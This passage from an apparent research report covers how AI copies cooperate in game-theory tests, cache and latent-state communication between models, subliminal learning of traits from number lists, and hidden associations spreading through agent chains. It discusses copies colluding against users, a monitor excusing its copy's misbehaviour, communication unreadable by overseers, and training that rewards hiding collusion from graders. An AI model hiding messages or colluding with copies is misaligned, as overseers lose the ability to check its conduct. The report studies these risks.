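The trend is about equally good evidence that the models follow evidential or functional decision theory. In a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, people who worked on the question set explained that the two theories agree on almost all of the questions. According to the commentary, Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses evidential theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory as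 correct in 100 answers out of 100. Whichever theory they favour, most capable models now seem to accept the argument for cooperating with a twin, at least when answering questions.

### Language models that face their copies

Tests of actual models give less clear-cut results. In Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), two models each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and could put any of them into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and the models split it equally. A model therefore got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed alone, but 1.6 if the other model contributed a point too.

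Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing another AI agent, and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. In the first study, three of the four models tended to contribute less to a supposed copy when instructed to put collective welfare first, and more when instructed to put their own score first. With reworded instructions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed less to a supposed copy in most cases. When four real copies of Sonnet 4 played together with instructions to benefit everyone, they contributed up to 2.5 points more if they knew they were copies. Being told they were playing copies clearly affected how much the models contributed, but the effect depended on the wording of the instructions and on the group. The repeated rounds also gave the models other reasons to cooperate.

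Kundu and colleagues removed this complication by having nine models play the prisoner's dilemma once. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level:

| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80% |
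| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

The models that cooperated mostly did so to raise their own score. Their written reasoning often resembled Hofstadter's argument and seldom mentioned the two players' joint welfare, so they apparently weren't cooperating out of kindness to a related model. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating its partner as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence.

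Kundu and colleagues define similarity as the chance that the other agent changes its plan when you change yours. In the game they tested, their theory favours cooperation when similarity is above 50%, so most models were somewhat more cautious than the theory implies they should be.

They were less cautious about where the score came from. In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a partner will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. The others could be easy to exploit, since a dishonest agent could claim to be 95% similar and then defect.

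Scores based on real behaviour weren't much more reliable. When the researchers compared models' answers to a very hard exam, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected. When the scores came from questions about morality or personality, the same pairs of models moved about 72% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. When models judged their own similarity to a partner from its answers and explanations, they often rated it as high even on the exam, where the answers differed a lot. None of these scores directly measures whether the partner's choice in this game depends on the same considerations, which is what an evidential reasoner needs to know.

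Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, used true copies instead of scores. They told 13 models only that the other players ran the same model, then had them play various games once each without communicating. On a scale where 0 is the standard prediction for selfish players and 1 is the best joint outcome, GPT-5.6 Luna scored around 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Every model was told it faced copies, so the results can't show how much this information helped. Models inclined to cooperate with any player would also score above 0.

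The smaller models also did much worse in teams. In games with four to six agents and three possible actions, almost all their scores were at or below the standard prediction. Kundu and colleagues likewise found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players.

### Why copies can agree on a bad choice

Because the twins choose alike, neither exploits the other. They either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Which they do depends on the reasoning they share. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, for example, both defect even though they can predict each other almost perfectly.

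The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, mentioned earlier, could talk to each other, but they all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Anthropic doesn't report the number of rounds or what the agents said, so it is hard to tell what went wrong.

They may all have followed the last-day reasoning that should have ruled out the vending-machine cartels. Suppose two copies play ten rounds and know which is the last. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 30 points. One copy plans to defect only in the tenth round and expects to earn 32, but the other has the same plan, so each earns 28. They each lose another 2 points for every round earlier they start defecting, until they defect from the start and earn 10 each. Promises don't help if both copies plan to break them in the same round.

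*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found something similar in ten-round games between three agents. Cooperation collapsed towards the end, and the agents' choices became more alike as they converged on not cooperating.

Training can push copies towards defection even when they start out cooperative. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the model Kimi K2.6 played a twin's dilemma in which a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned nothing. The training method collected 16 attempts at a time, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

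This method always favours defection in a mixed group. If 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate, cooperators average about −0.07 and defectors about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though 16 cooperators would earn more than 16 defectors. It rewards an attempt for acting differently from its copies, but an agent playing its twin can't count on doing that.

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi's answers about decision theory had changed along with its play. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer that causal decision theory is correct. It answered that cooperating with a twin is irrational 18 times out of 20, up from none. On the attitude questions, roughly a third of the answers that had fitted only evidential theory now fitted only causal theory. The experiment used one model in a setting designed to produce the effect with few resources, and companies are unlikely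 to train their models on exactly this game. But many kinds of group training could reward an agent for doing better than its copies, which might have a weaker effect in the same direction.

Whether developers should try to prevent this depends on what they want the copies to do. Copies that share a power supply would do better if each reasoned that the others will be as restrained as it is. But Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might also collude against their users, and a model that monitors its own copy could use the same reasoning to justify not reporting the copy's misbehaviour. A company that uses one model for both jobs may have trouble training it to cooperate with its copies in sharing power but not in hiding misbehaviour.

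## Communication through numbers and internal states

Models can pass information to one another in forms that people can't read. Developers have built systems in which one model passes its internal calculations directly to another, which is faster than writing a message. A model trained on lists of numbers that another model generated can also pick up that model's preference for cats, even though the lists mention no animals.

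### What a model keeps in memory

A language model turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer recalculates the list, taking the earlier tokens into account. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate how likely each possible next token is, then picks one.

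Each time the model processes a new token, every layer looks back at the earlier ones. Recalculating the information it needs from them would be slow, so the model stores two lists of numbers for every token at every layer. The "key" helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the "value" holds the information passed to them. These lists form the key-value cache, a working memory of everything the model has read and written so far.

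A text message omits most of the sending agent's internal state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information. The hidden state behind that choice contains 1,024 numbers even in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, though many of them may be useless to other agents.

### Passing one model's memory to another

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of different models. Both models read the same question. A small network called a fuser then adds information from the cache of one model, the Sharer, to the cache of the other, the Receiver. The Receiver writes the answer.

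The caches aren't interchangeable, because each model has learned its own way of encoding text. The fuser learned to translate between them by training on 500,000 examples, while the two models stayed unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Receiver's cache with the translation instead of adding to it, the Receiver got only 20.7% of multiple-choice questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

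The table shows average accuracy on four tests, with Qwen3-0.6B as the Receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the Sharer:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Sharer alone | 41.6% |
| Sharer writes the Receiver a message | 42.6% |
| Receiver combines its cache with that of its own copy | 46.4% |
| Receiver combines its cache with the Sharer's | 48.0% |

On one of these tests, sharing caches cut the time per question from 1.6 seconds to 0.45, mainly because the Sharer no longer had to write an 80-token message. Fu and colleagues report that, across their main experiments, sharing caches was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than sending text and 2.5 times as fast on average.

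The accuracy gain is harder to interpret than the speed gain. A Receiver paired with a copy of itself gained 9.5 of the 11 points, even though the copy had no additional information. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the trained fuser rather than from the other model's knowledge. The models that exchanged text had no comparable training in doing so.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed the text each agent writes for its own reasoning as well. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. A model normally picks a token and takes it as its next input. Each of the other three agents instead takes its last hidden state, after a simple conversion that makes the state resemble an ordinary input. It repeats this for up to 80 steps and then passes its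 whole cache to the next agent.

This method needs no training, because all four agents run the same model. Zou and colleagues prove that passing a cache to the next agent has the same effect as giving it everything the previous agent read and produced. Passing the cache therefore saves time but adds no information, so any extra information must come from the steps the agents never turned into text.

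Across nine tests, agents using the method produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text, and ran about four times as fast. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, but not in every case. On a set of easy science questions, one model improved from 96.4% to 98.6%, while a larger one fell from 99.1% to 98.8%.

Both methods need direct access to the models' internal states, which customers of a closed model don't get. They also need either identical models or a trained translator between them. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) again uses four copies of one model. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes work on a common representation that different models could share without changing their own weights.

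The tests used fairly small models and mostly short questions, so we can't tell from them how much large agents would gain on a long project. The coding pairs in CooperBench most often failed because one agent didn't use information it already had, and a faster channel wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### What people lose when agents stop writing

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the agents wrote their messages and reasoning in English. In the four-agent system, a person can read the question and the solver's answer but nothing in between. If the critic led the solver to do something harmful, investigators would have no message to read. Saving the caches would preserve the evidence, but as millions of numbers rather than readable text.

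Fu and colleagues list this as a possible benefit, because models could work together without exposing private text. An overseer, however, would want to read what the agents share. A developer could also ask each agent for a written summary, but that would use up some of the time saved, and the summary might not match what the agent passed on. Text can be inaccurate too. Some CooperBench agents reported changes that weren't in the merged program, but a person can at least compare a written claim with the code.

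The trade looks best where a program can check the final answer, as with a computer-checked proof, and worst where agents can act on the world before giving that answer.

Companies may also lose readable messages without meaning to. Anderson points out that training agents to work together with limited tokens and turns creates pressure for more efficient messages, which people may find harder to interpret.

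### How a liking for cats passes through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and seven co-authors described an effect they called subliminal learning. Later studies have repeated their main experiment, which works like this:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
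3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used 25,800 lists. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named the cat only 3% of the time. When training could make only very restricted changes to the weights, through a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

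Feng and colleagues suspect that a more restricted student absorbs more because restrictions favour simple solutions. An unrestricted student can match the teacher's numbers through many small, unrelated adjustments, while a restricted one has to find a single adjustment that explains them all, such as liking cats. Adding more lists also strengthened the effect, but repeating the same lists did not.

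Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). That now looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model while training all of its weights. But Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can be fragile. In one case, they trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with an instruction at the top identifying the student as ChatGPT. The student later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that instruction but only 13% without it, compared with about 9% before training.

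Animal preferences are harmless, but models can pass on other traits in similar ways. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that agents inherited a teacher's unsafe habit from examples that contained only safe behaviour. Companies often train small, cheap agents on the output of a larger one, so a flaw in one teacher could spread to every agent trained on its output.

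### Why the student usually has to be the same model

A made-up model with two weights shows how this can happen. The first weight is the model's preference for cats, and the model's typical number is twice the first weight plus the second. Both weights start at 0. When the teacher's first weight rises to 1, its typical number becomes 2.

A student whose weights also start at 0 now trains to produce the number 2. Training adjusts the first weight twice as much as the second, because the first has twice the effect on the number. The student reaches 2 when its weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so it has picked up 80% of the teacher's liking for cats from numbers alone. In a different model, the first weight might control something else, such as a liking for tea, so the same training might not pass on the liking for cats.

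Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem along these lines. In a simplified version, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how each weight affects the outputs that the student is copying. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *Jd*. One small training step of size *η*, which reduces the squared difference, changes the student's weights by *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

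*s* · *d* = *η*|*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher. It moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless *Jd* is zero, which would mean the trait had no effect on the outputs. The argument holds only if the student and teacher start from the same model, because otherwise the same *J* wouldn't describe both.

The theorem covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee anything about later ones. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) therefore follows a full training run in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and also had three spare outputs with no meaning. The student learned only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised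 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At a typical step, only a tiny part of the student's movement was toward learning digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part from every step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that many tiny pushes of the kind the theorem describes cause the effect, at least in a network this small.

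In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models' activations. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in one direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the effect on the student nearly disappeared. Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from another company's model family barely improved at counting letters, although it could learn the skill when trained directly.

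But the barrier between models isn't absolute. Tang and colleagues trained many small models on number lists and compared them with control students, whose lists came from models without the preference. The last column shows the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, counting only students that beat every control:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
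|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared model makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Starting from the same random weights helped much less than being the same trained model. Transfer between different models may be easier through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues discuss preferences that passed between different models through filtered answers to everyday questions, probably because subtle traces of the preferences survived the filter.

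### Can an association spread through conversation?

Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, but agents that work together usually only exchange messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden association can spread through messages. They tried telling a model to love each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers and picked the numbers that most increased its preference for a particular animal. For example, telling the model to love 613 made it more likely to choose the lion.

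They then put six agents running that model in a chain. They told the first agent to favour the number and spread its love of the number. The other five had ordinary instructions, and each received a message from the agent before it and wrote one to the next. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded conversations that had mentioned the target animal, which made up under 1% of the total.

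The association spread along the chain of agents but weakened on the way. The researchers compared ten numbers linked to the lion with ten random numbers. On average, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often after a conversation about a linked number as after one about a random number. The ratio was 6 for the second agent and 2 for the last. The effect was still statistically significant at the end of the chain for only three of the ten animals.

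Even large ratios can describe rare events. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as the model did without any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the rate without conversation was at most 0.07%. The last agent named the lion at 9.4 times that rate, which is less than 1% of its answers.

Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful, and tested them in a chain of three agents. The last agent correctly answered 73.8% of questions about common misconceptions after the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after the "truthful" ones. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number did.

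Anderson considers associations like these much harder to filter or monitor than ordinary messages that spread bad ideas. A filter for mentions of lions would find nothing here, and rewording the messages wouldn't remove the number. But the agents praised 613 openly, and a monitor could detect several of them doing so even if it couldn't identify the number's link to the lion. Mixing models should also help, because a number linked to the lion in one model may have no such link in another.

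### What happened by design and what didn't

Engineers build cache sharing on purpose. An agent that can only write text and call tools can't set it up itself unless it can reach the software that runs the models. A developer who wants a readable record can leave cache sharing out.

With subliminal learning, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its preference, but the transfer was a side effect. Some teachers were instructed to fill their answers with their love of the animal and may have been trying to signal it, but Blank and colleagues got the same effect without any such instruction, by shifting the teacher's activations directly. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They changed models' stated favourite animals with random numbers, by choosing which numbers the training would ignore. The link between numbers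 and animals must therefore already exist inside the model that learns.

The chain of agents falls somewhere in between. People found the number and told the first agent to spread it, and the later agents passed it on with no sign that they knew about the lion. To use such a link deliberately, an agent would have to know what effect a number has on the receiver and want that effect. None of these experiments showed an agent doing so.

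Researchers have also studied whether models can deliberately hide messages in ordinary text. Anderson warns that training could encourage this even if no developer wants it. If an automated grader penalises agents for the collusion it detects, but collusion still earns a high reward, agents that hide it better will score higher.
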